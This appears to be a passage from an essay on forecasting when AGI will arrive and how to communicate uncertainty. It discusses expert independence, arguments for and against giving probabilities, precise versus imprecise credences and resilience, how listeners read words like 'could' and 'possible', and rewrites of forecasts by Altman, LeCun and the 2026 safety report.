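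Finally, a layperson can ask whether experts who agree reached their views separately. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. They will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence and leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose a person begins with even odds that AGI will arrive by 2035. Three experts then predict that it will, and each is twice as likely to predict this if it is true as if it is false. If they judged independently, her odds should rise to 8:1, or 89%. If the second and third are repeating the first, her odds should rise only to 2:1, or 67%.

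Experts' forecasts are only partly independent of one another. In November 2026 many forecasters moved to earlier dates within a few days, and Zvi describes them as responding to the same METR report. Each judged for themselves what it meant, but if METR's estimate is wrong, they will all have moved too far. Zvi adds that much of the report did not surprise anyone who had believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress.

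The AI Futures Project had a similar difficulty in its own work. By August it had three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. All three gave nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo said made him somewhat more confident, but he had chosen inputs for all three himself. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed what they already believed, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. Some of the disagreement within the group also has no calculation behind it. In an earlier AI Futures Project post, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors compared their dates and guessed that, apart from the model's inputs, the biggest difference between them was "a pure vibes-level difference".

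## Whether to give a number at all

When two well-informed forecasters disagree about AGI partly because of a feeling, a listener may wonder why either of them uses numbers. Some people would give no probability, while others would give a single one, such as 30%, or a range, such as 10% to 50%.

### Refusing to give a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a probability must be able to justify that probability. They accept such forecasts as an academic activity, think companies may find them helpful, and largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can sensibly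 give probabilities to one-off events.

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can point to similar past cases, as a car insurer does with other drivers in the same city. She can calculate the probability from a theory, as Sherlock Holmes does when he deduces that a suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel and puts the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because her earlier forecasts turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. Past animal extinctions aren't evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine, no theory covers the question, and skill at forecasting elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same forecaster about an alien landing.

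Their main evidence is the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, in which superforecasters and experts spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows both groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

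Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation. Some of the reasons were that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

A forecaster's record can't show whom to trust here, they argue, because exaggerating a tiny risk hardly affects anyone's score. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95%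 chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and the average difference in score on those events is so small that luck outweighs it.

Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either rule. But nobody will ever make that many forecasts about comparable catastrophes, so the argument still holds.

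Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that forecasters have a reason to give high estimates, since giving 0% to something that happens can permanently ruin a logarithmic score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. She can expect the best score if she reports the average, about 1.1%. That is about 11 times the figure she considers most likely, but it isn't an exaggeration, because her estimate should include the small chance that the risk is large.

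Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers help people communicate. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

### What carries over to arrival

Much of this argument depends on extinction being improbable and unlike anything in the past. The arrival of AGI is different in both respects. Hardly any of the forecasters in the previous section treat it as a one-in-a-million event, and it takes few forecasts to reveal errors about middling probabilities. Suppose 25 independent events each have a 20% chance of happening. Someone who gives each a 20% chance has about a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score than someone who gives each 50%.

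Arrival also has a rough reference class. Davidson's 11 ambitious technologies are a loose comparison, but they resemble AGI more than the extinction of an animal species resembles human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters can also predict milestones on the way to advanced AI, such as a test score or a level of spending, and then check their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably keep doing so. They also think that a forecast used to prepare for economic disruption doesn't have to satisfy every reasonable person, because less is at stake.

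Milestones are of limited help, because Epoch AI's comparison suggests that a good record of forecasting test scores may be weak evidence of how well someone forecasts AGI.

A probability of AGI is also uninformative until the speaker says what would count as AGI. When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

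So someone who has thought about whether AGI will arrive can't refuse to give a number on the ground that no evidence bears on the question. Someone who hasn't looked at the evidence can reasonably answer "I don't know enough to say." That is better than making up a number, which a listener may mistake for a considered view.

### Giving one number

People who refuse to give numbers usually still state probabilities in words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or something comparable. A commenter objected that it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Readers also can't tell whether "likely" means 55% or 95%.

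Forecasters who defend numbers often argue that they make a speaker accountable. If a columnist writes in 2026 that AGI "could well" arrive by 2030, she can claim to have been right whatever happens. If she writes 80%, readers can score that forecast along with her others. They can also see when she changes her mind. In mid-December 2021, the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% overnight on February 11, and the invasion began on February 24. During the same weeks, commentators published articles arguing that Russia would or would not invade, and a reader would have had trouble telling from them whether the danger was growing.

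Another argument for giving a number is that people have to act, and their actions imply odds anyway. The city council in the earlier example should pay $2 million for its retraining scheme if the chance of AGI by 2035 is above 4%. A councillor who says nobody can put a number on that chance but votes against the scheme is acting as though it were below 4%, unless she has some other reason for her vote. If she would support the scheme at $2 million but not at $10 million, she is acting as though the chance were between 4% and 20%. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this way of thinking about probability, in effect defined a person's credence by the bets she would accept.

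But the councillor's opinions may not be precise enough to give a single figure. Asked whether the scheme would be worth $6 million, she may be undecided, and a discount of $1,000 probably wouldn't settle the matter for her. It would if she thought the scheme worth exactly $6 million, so being undecided is not the same as valuing it at that figure.

### Giving a range

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste. Any precise probability that the next thing will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems unjustified. Many philosophers conclude that a reasonable person should have an imprecise credence, a degree of belief better represented by a range of probabilities than by one number. Here the range might be 10% to 80%. They think the evidence is too thin to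 support an exact figure, however clever the person is, not that she has one in her head and can't find it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the view of one of them, James M. Joyce. He distinguishes the balance of the evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about a coin may both say that heads has a 50% chance. The balance is the same, but only the first person has much evidence. Joyce would give the first person a credence of exactly 50% and the second a range from 0 to 100%. He pictures the range as a committee inside the person's head. Each member has a precise credence that fits the evidence, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on.

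Some of people's choices make more sense if they think this way. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse. With a range from 0 to two-thirds for blue, the choices are easy to explain. People are avoiding the bets whose odds they don't know. (They may also suspect that whoever filled the urn has rigged it, in which case ordinary probabilities can explain their choices.)

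Ranges can also come from combining precise numbers. Suppose a speaker gives a 70% chance that researchers will find good enough algorithms for AGI by 2035 and a 60% chance that there will be enough computing power by then. If she has no idea how the two are connected, the chance of both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is 60% if the algorithms are always found when there is enough computing power, and 30% if the two occur together as rarely as possible. Multiplying the numbers gives 42%, but that is the chance of both only if the two are independent, which she has no grounds to assume.

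### Acting on a range

A range doesn't always make a decision harder. Suppose the councillor's credence runs from 10% to 50%. At $2 million, the scheme is worth supporting if the chance is above 4%. Her whole range is above that, so she should support it. At $30 million, the chance would have to be above 60%, so she should oppose it. At $10 million, it would have to be above 20%, and her range includes figures on both sides of that, so it doesn't settle the decision.

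Elga thinks there is no good account of what to do when the committee is split. His argument uses two bets, adapted here to whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Someone offers Bet A, waits for an answer, and then offers Bet B. The person choosing knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about the money, and learns nothing about AGI between the offers.

| | AGI arrives by 2035 | It doesn't |
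|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Anyone who takes both bets is sure to gain $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with a single credence never refuses both, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%. But if someone's credence is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet is attractive at some points in the range and unattractive at others. If that leaves her free to accept or refuse each bet, she may refuse both and miss a certain $5.

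She could instead follow the midpoint of her range, 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to require her to bet as if she had one.

Or she could decide that refusing Bet A commits her to taking Bet B. She might become more confident that AGI is coming once she has refused to bet against it, but her choice isn't evidence about AGI, just as putting on a waterproof poncho isn't evidence that it will rain. She might instead keep her opinions and plan to take Bet B. But when Bet B arrives, accepting or refusing it has the same consequences as if she had never been offered Bet A. She cares only about money, so Elga sees no reason why the earlier offer should matter. He concludes that a perfectly rational person would always have a precise credence, though two such people might have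 different ones.

Elga later acknowledged, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument does not defeat one rule. A person can judge each option by the committee member most pessimistic about it, then choose the option that looks best. She sees that if she takes Bet A, she will want Bet B too and be sure of $5, and that if she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and get nothing. So she takes both. The drawback is that someone who follows this rule will sometimes pay to avoid learning something.

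An example from the philosopher Roger White shows how that can happen. Suppose Maria has no idea whether a village has more than 400 inhabitants, and her credence that it does runs from 0 to 100%. A friend who knows the answer covers the markings on a fair coin and writes "more than 400" on one side and "400 or fewer" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. Before the toss, Maria gives heads a 50% chance. The coin lands showing "more than 400", so it has landed heads if the village has more than 400 inhabitants and tails if it doesn't. Her credence in heads therefore now runs from 0 to 100%, as it would have if the coin had shown "400 or fewer".

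White finds it absurd that seeing the coin, which is so uninformative, should turn a precise credence into complete uncertainty whichever way it lands. Defenders of ranges reply that every member of Maria's committee is behaving sensibly. A member who was 90% sure the village is large, for example, should now be 90% sure of heads. But suppose Maria can win $15 on heads or lose $10 on tails, and follows the pessimistic rule. While the coin is hidden, the bet is worth $2.50 to her. Once she has seen the coin, she will refuse the bet because some member of her committee is certain it landed tails. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look.

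Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend ranges differently. They argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that a person with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of decisions. On their view, it can even be permissible to refuse both bets. That is hard to accept when the bets come a minute apart and the person knows about both, but easier when decisions come years apart, as decisions about AI usually do. Elga's argument doesn't show that an ordinary speaker is wrong to say "10% to 50%", but anyone who has to make a decision will need a way to choose when the range doesn't settle it.

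### Learning from evidence

A very wide range raises another difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces at least to the philosopher Isaac Levi in 1980. Suppose three people with different probability ranges for AGI by 2035 all see a result that is eight times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Each multiplies the odds at both ends of their range by eight. They later see two more results, equally strong and independent of the first.

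| Range at the start | After one result | After three results |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 80% | 47% to 97% | 98% to over 99.9% |
| 1% to 99% | 7% to 99.9% | 84% to over 99.9% |
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

The third person's range hasn't changed and never will, because multiplying odds of zero always gives zero, and every figure between 0 and 100% remains possible too. He has made himself unable to learn, though he may think he is being open-minded. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Susanna Rinard responds that nobody should ever have a range of 0 to 100%. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that people who start in complete ignorance can't learn, but pointed out that people who start with slightly less than complete ignorance can.

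These replies work, but they require someone to choose where the range ends, and that choice matters a good deal. After the three results, a lower end of 1% rises to 84%, while a lower end of 0.1% rises to only 34%. If the evidence is too thin to support one precise number, it is odd to expect it to support two, so some philosophers let the ends of the range be vague as well.

Ranges also make forecasters harder to hold accountable. If a forecaster says "5% to 95%" about everything, no outcome will count against her. The Brier score rewards people for giving the single number they really believe, but *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) argues from a mathematical theorem that no formula can do the same for ranges. This weakens the case for ranges wherever accountability was the reason for giving numbers.

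### Reporting a number and its resilience

People often give a range because a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A speaker can show this by also stating the number's resilience, meaning how little new evidence would change it.

Suppose researchers set a long series of comparable AI milestones, each with a deadline. Anna and Ben both say there is a 50% chance that AI will meet the next one. Anna knows nothing about how often AI meets such deadlines, so she treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Ben has followed about a hundred earlier milestones, and AI met roughly half of them. Statisticians describe Anna's belief as a uniform prior, or Beta(1, 1), and Ben's as Beta(50, 50). For someone who starts from Beta(*a*, *b*) and then sees *s* successes and *f* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

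(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

This is Laplace's rule of succession with *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures, instead of one of each.

| Chance that AI meets the next milestone | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one success | 67% | 50% |
| After five successes | 86% | 52% |
| After five failures instead | 14% | 48% |

After five successes, Anna's estimate is 6/7 and Ben's is 55/105. Neither has made a mistake, because five results add a lot to Anna's evidence and very little to Ben's. They disagreed about longer runs even before any results came in, when Anna gave AI a 17% chance of meeting all of the next five deadlines and Ben gave it 3.4%. So precise probabilities can represent how much evidence a person has, although you can't tell this from their answer about the next milestone alone.

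Resilience can't explain everything that defenders of ranges want it to, such as why people in Ellsberg's example avoid unknown odds. For a single bet on the next milestone, Anna and Ben should both pay 50 cents for a chance to win a dollar, even though their estimates differ in resilience. But resilience matters for decisions that can wait. Anna should want to see a few results before she commits to anything expensive, whereas Ben would gain little by waiting.

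Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends that speakers give their best estimate together with its resilience. For example, a speaker might say 0.37 and add that another hour's thought would probably double or halve it. Lewis prefers this to "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", which lose information. If an analyst rounds a 12% risk of famine to 10%, everything she calculates from it will be out by a sixth. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10% measurably worsens their scores. Researchers haven't detected a similar loss for ordinary forecasters, but Lewis suspects that it exists and is too small to find.

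The drawback of an unrounded number is that it can sound like expertise. If a stranger in a pub says that AGI has a 12.4% chance of arriving by 2030, people will assume that she has calculated it. Saying how resilient her estimate is should help, and it needn't make them trust her less. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes research in which people who saw a number with its uncertainty became less confident in the number, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source. For AGI, rounding to the nearest 5% probably loses little, except near 0 or 100%, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters a lot.

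A speaker might therefore say, "I give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. Another week of reading would probably move that estimate about ten points, and I can't tell which way." She shouldn't be able to tell which way, because if she expected the reading to raise her estimate, she ought to raise it now.

She can be more specific by naming an event that would change her estimate. Suppose she says she will raise it to 60% if an AI runs a small business for a year without help by the end of 2029, and lower it to 15% if none does. These numbers fit her current 30% only if she gives that event a one in three chance, since a third of 60% plus two-thirds of 15% is 30%. This gives listeners a second forecast, which they can check years before 2035.

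They can also check her claim about how resilient her estimate is. If she says a week of reading will move it by ten points, and such weeks keep moving it by forty, she knew less than she thought. Forecasting models can fail in the same way. The AI Futures Project's model did in November 2026, when METR's report showed much faster progress than the model had predicted.

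## The words speakers choose, and what listeners hear

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 will often leave out the number. In conversation and in headlines, people mostly say that AGI "could" come by then, or that it is "possible" or "unlikely". Psychologists call these words verbal probabilities, and their experiments suggest that listeners often infer a different probability from the one the speaker had in mind.

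### "Possible", "can" and "could"

The simplest experiment is to ask people to turn a word into a number. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) asked 43 Norwegian psychology students what probability a speaker has in mind when saying "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours." The average answer was 53%, slightly above the 40% to 50% that people typically give for "possible". The average answer for "certain" was 92%.

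The researchers then reversed the task by showing 50 people a bar chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted. The times ran from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with most batteries near the middle and very few at either end. Participants had to complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours" with the figure that seemed most natural. About three-quarters chose the longest time, which hardly anyone should have done if "possible" meant a chance of about 50%. About as many chose the maximum in two similar tasks, one on weight loss from a diet and one on shrinking jeans. Most of them also added the words "up to".

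People use "can" in the same way. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that people say such a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. Most speakers use "can" for outcomes so extreme that they are unlikely, but other participants who interpreted these sentences thought that even outcomes that "can" happen were probable. Teigen and Filkuková call this a communication paradox.

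*People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes a study in which participants saw a range of sea-level projections and picked a rise of 45 cm as "possible". Only 10% of the projections showed that rise, but the same participants later put its chance at 50%.

The preference for extremes is just as strong among people who are good with numbers, which suggests that it doesn't come from misreading the charts. Juanchich and colleagues tested whether people take "3.5 hours" to mean "up to 3.5 hours", which is a much safer prediction. Only a minority read predictions that way, and they gave no higher probabilities than the rest.

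The preference for extremes depends on the word, however. When the researchers let 114 British participants choose both the word and the figure, only about 15% of the usable predictions were about extreme values. Most were about the middle of the range, though people still overestimated how probable those outcomes were. In other experiments, people found predictions of middle values more useful and predictions of extremes more interesting. That may partly explain why "could" is so common in headlines.

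Now suppose a researcher gives AI a 10% chance of surpassing humans by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Asked how soon it might happen, she says, "AI could surpass humans by 2030." With a date, the extreme is the earliest year she takes seriously, so 2030 corresponds to the 3.5-hour battery. Her sentence is defensible, since a 10% chance is far from ruled out. But a listener who hears "could" as the students heard "possible" will think she means about 50%. If he is on the city council described earlier, he may vote for a $10 million retraining scheme that is worth funding only if the chance is above 20%, and believe he is following her advice. (The 50% is an extrapolation from batteries and sea levels, not a measurement of how people hear this sentence.)

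A sceptic can mislead people in the same way by saying that AGI "could take until 2100" when he thinks the chance of that is only 10%. Either speaker can avoid this by adding a probability or the date they think most likely.

Two phrases that convey the same probability can lead to different decisions. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a woman considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Some participants read that there was "some possibility" it would help, and nearly all of them said she should try it. Others read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help, and only a third recommended it. People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

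The first phrase makes people think of reasons the treatment might work, and the second makes them think of reasons it might not. "There is some possibility of AGI by 2035" and "it is quite uncertain whether AGI will come by 2035" probably differ in the same way. A speaker can therefore make AGI sound more or less worth preparing for without changing the probability she has in mind.

### Bad news sounds more probable

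Listeners also tend to hear a higher probability when the outcome is worse, an effect called the severity bias. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, separately, that they would "possibly" go deaf. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor meant. On average, the best match was 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

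The researchers suspected that people heard "possibly" as politeness, so they asked whether the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news tactfully. Of the participants, 17% thought he was being tactful about insomnia and 60% thought so about deafness. Those who thought he was being tactful about deafness put its probability at 74% on average, against 55% among those who thought he was unsure. The bias disappeared among the 295 people who thought he was unsure about both conditions. These results fit the politeness explanation but don't prove it, because people who already thought deafness was probable might have decided for that reason that the doctor was being tactful.

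A worker whose manager says AI will "possibly" replace her might suspect him of softening the blow, but it is less clear that newspaper readers would suspect a columnist of tact. Politeness may not be the only cause of the bias, however. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen found that people think side effects that "can" happen are more common than benefits that "can" happen. So a person might hear a higher probability in "AI could take your job" than in "AI could cure your disease", even if the speaker thinks the two equally likely. Someone who wants to say only that AGI may arrive should therefore keep that claim separate from claims about any disaster that might follow.

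### One word, many numbers

Averages hide how much listeners disagree. Adam Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports on an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. His *CAPphrase* explains that each person gave a percentage for 19 phrases and also judged which phrase in a pair conveyed the higher probability. People split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40% to 50% chance in the United Kingdom. The participants were volunteers, so the exact averages may not hold for the public. But if even people interested enough to take the quiz can't agree on this phrase, a report that calls AGI by 2035 "a realistic possibility" will leave its readers with very different impressions.

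Many organisations have tried to solve this problem by publishing a scale. The table shows three that Teigen compares.

| Term | Climate panel (IPCC) | NATO | European Food Safety Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 60–90% | 66–90% |
| Even chance, or "about as likely as not" | 33–66% | 40–60% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–40% | 10–33% |

Even these scales can assign different terms to the same probability. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 38% chance would call it "unlikely" on NATO's scale and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's.

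The greater difficulty is that readers don't follow the scales. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, proposed one of the first in the 1960s. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* describes a later survey of NATO officers, who read sentences identical except for the probability word. The officers knew Kent's scale but clearly didn't use it.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether presenting probability words differently would help readers understand them as intended. Their 924 participants read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. When participants saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 32%. When the official range appeared in brackets after each word, the overlap rose to 66%. A link to the full scale barely helped,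 partly because fewer than half of the people given the link opened it.

Another approach is to fit the scale to its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) worked out how people already used four of the climate panel's phrases, divided the range from 0 to 100% among the phrases to match, and found that the new scale communicated better than the official one. This should help most when an organisation writes for the same readers year after year. Someone making a single statement about AI can more easily put the number beside the word, as in "unlikely (about 20%)".

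### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates the probability of an outcome on its likelihood scale and confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. It resembles the resilience of a credence, which is how little a degree of belief would change with new evidence.

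The forecasts described earlier differ so much that it is reasonable to call the arrival of AGI by 2040 "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33% to 66%. Confidence in that judgment should be low, because the science is unsettled and the experts' dates are decades apart. In the panel's style, one could write, "AGI is about as likely as not to arrive by 2040 (low confidence)." One could also say that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads, but with very high confidence.

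Without the confidence scale, the sentence about AGI would sound like the sentence about the coin. But a hurried reader may take "low confidence" to mean that AGI is improbable, so it is safer to state the reason: "The chance is roughly even, but the evidence is thin and the experts disagree." The IPCC generally gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high, so a strict editor might object to giving one for this claim.

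The scales also don't cover every word the panel uses. Teigen notes that the panel's reports repeatedly use "can" and "could", which have no official meaning.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Speakers often leave out their doubts because they fear looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a range, and others saw it with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

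| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a sentence admitting uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made hardly any difference to trust, and the small drop in the first column could easily be due to chance. The sentence reduced trust in the number substantially and trust in the writers slightly. In the second experiment, neither form of uncertainty significantly reduced trust in the source. The sentence may have reduced trust more than the range because it didn't specify how large the uncertainty was, so readers could imagine it was enormous.

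These experiments were about present facts, such as how many tigers are left in India. People may react differently to forecasts, because they expect the future to be uncertain and so might forgive a forecaster's doubts more easily. The weather and climate research that Teigen reviews supports this, since people trusted forecasts that gave a range more than forecasts of a single value. A range of dates for AGI might therefore seem more credible than a single year, though AGI forecasts have no track record like that of weather forecasts.

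A speaker who sounds sure may still have an advantage. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied how a mistake affects that advantage. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt, and was either right or wrong about when a thief had left a room. The students believed the confident witness more than the doubtful one when the witness was right, but less when the witness was wrong.

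In a second study, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants preferred the less confident one.

In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that a source's credibility depends on whether the source was justified in believing the claim. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports that people forgave a confident speaker who had strong evidence but turned out to be wrong, and trusted a confident speaker less if he was right only by luck. By that standard, a columnist who was sure on a hunch that AGI would arrive shouldn't gain much credit if it does.

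But in these experiments people learned about the evidence or the mistake within minutes. Someone who announces in 2026 that AGI will certainly arrive by 2045, or certainly won't, can benefit from sounding sure for nearly two decades. Listeners can judge the speaker sooner by asking for forecasts about next year, since the witnesses lost credibility over mistakes about side details.

### Three statements, rewritten

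In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." This is a claim about present methods, and it is stronger than saying that OpenAI had a promising approach. The post is mostly a memoir of the company's first nine years. Altman mentioned that its models could now do complex reasoning and that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users, but neither fact shows that the company knew how to build AGI. He may have relied on unpublished results. But most researchers in the AAAI survey published that March doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce AGI.

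A version that fits the evidence he gave might read:

> "We think our present methods will probably be enough to build AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Our models have become much better at reasoning, and we expect that to continue. We haven't shown that this improvement will carry over to long, open-ended jobs, and many researchers disagree with us."

Altman could still be optimistic in this version, but readers would know that he was extrapolating. In the next sentence of the original, he wrote more carefully that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger nevertheless lists this among its failed predictions. Strictly speaking, a statement that something "may" happen isn't false if it doesn't happen, but the ledger's compilers evidently read it as a forecast, as many other readers must have.

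Yann LeCun sounded just as sure in the other direction. On the Big Technology podcast in March 2025, he said there was "absolutely no way" that merely scaling up language models would lead to human-level AI. He expected systems that would feel like having someone with a PhD beside you, but would have a gigantic memory rather than the ability to invent solutions to new problems. He supported this with an account of how such models work and what they lack.

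He was talking only about language models that companies simply make larger, and he has proposed another route to machine intelligence himself. But a listener could easily have heard that human-level AI isn't coming. His remark about new problems has held up poorly, since AI models have now done very well on unfamiliar puzzle worlds and expert-level mathematics problems. He could reply that companies also trained these models on particular kinds of task, rather than just making them larger. That would save his main claim but make it less relevant to what companies are building.

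A version that matches his argument might be:

> "I think there is only about a 10% chance that larger language models trained on text will be enough for human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what a child learns by seeing and handling things. I'm less sure about models that also learn from video or practice. I can't tell from this argument how soon another method will work."

The 10% allows for the chance that the argument is mistaken. LeCun might defend a lower figure, but "absolutely no way" leaves no room for error in an argument that other experts dispute.

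The official statement has the opposite fault. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The report says progress between then and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Its reasons include possible shortages of data or energy and the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. It also notes that developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

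This statement is defensible, but its three outcomes cover practically everything that could happen by 2030, so no result could prove it wrong. A minister also can't tell from "plausible" and "could" which outcome to plan for. If she heard each "could" as a 50% chance, her probabilities for the three outcomes would add up to 150%.

The authors had good reason to be cautious about 2030, but their evidence supported a firmer statement about the next two years. The trend had lasted for years, and companies were already paying for the computing power to continue it. A version using both of the climate panel's scales might be:

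> "AI systems are likely (at least a 66% chance) to keep improving at about their recent pace, or faster, until the end of 2027. We have medium confidence in this, because the trend has lasted for several years and developers are already building the data centres they need. We have low confidence in any forecast for 2028 to 2030. A shortage of data or energy would slow progress and AI that does research would speed it up, but we can't say which is more probable."

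The 66% is a judgement, and someone else might choose a different figure from the same evidence. But anyone who reads this version at the end of 2027 can check whether its first sentence came true.
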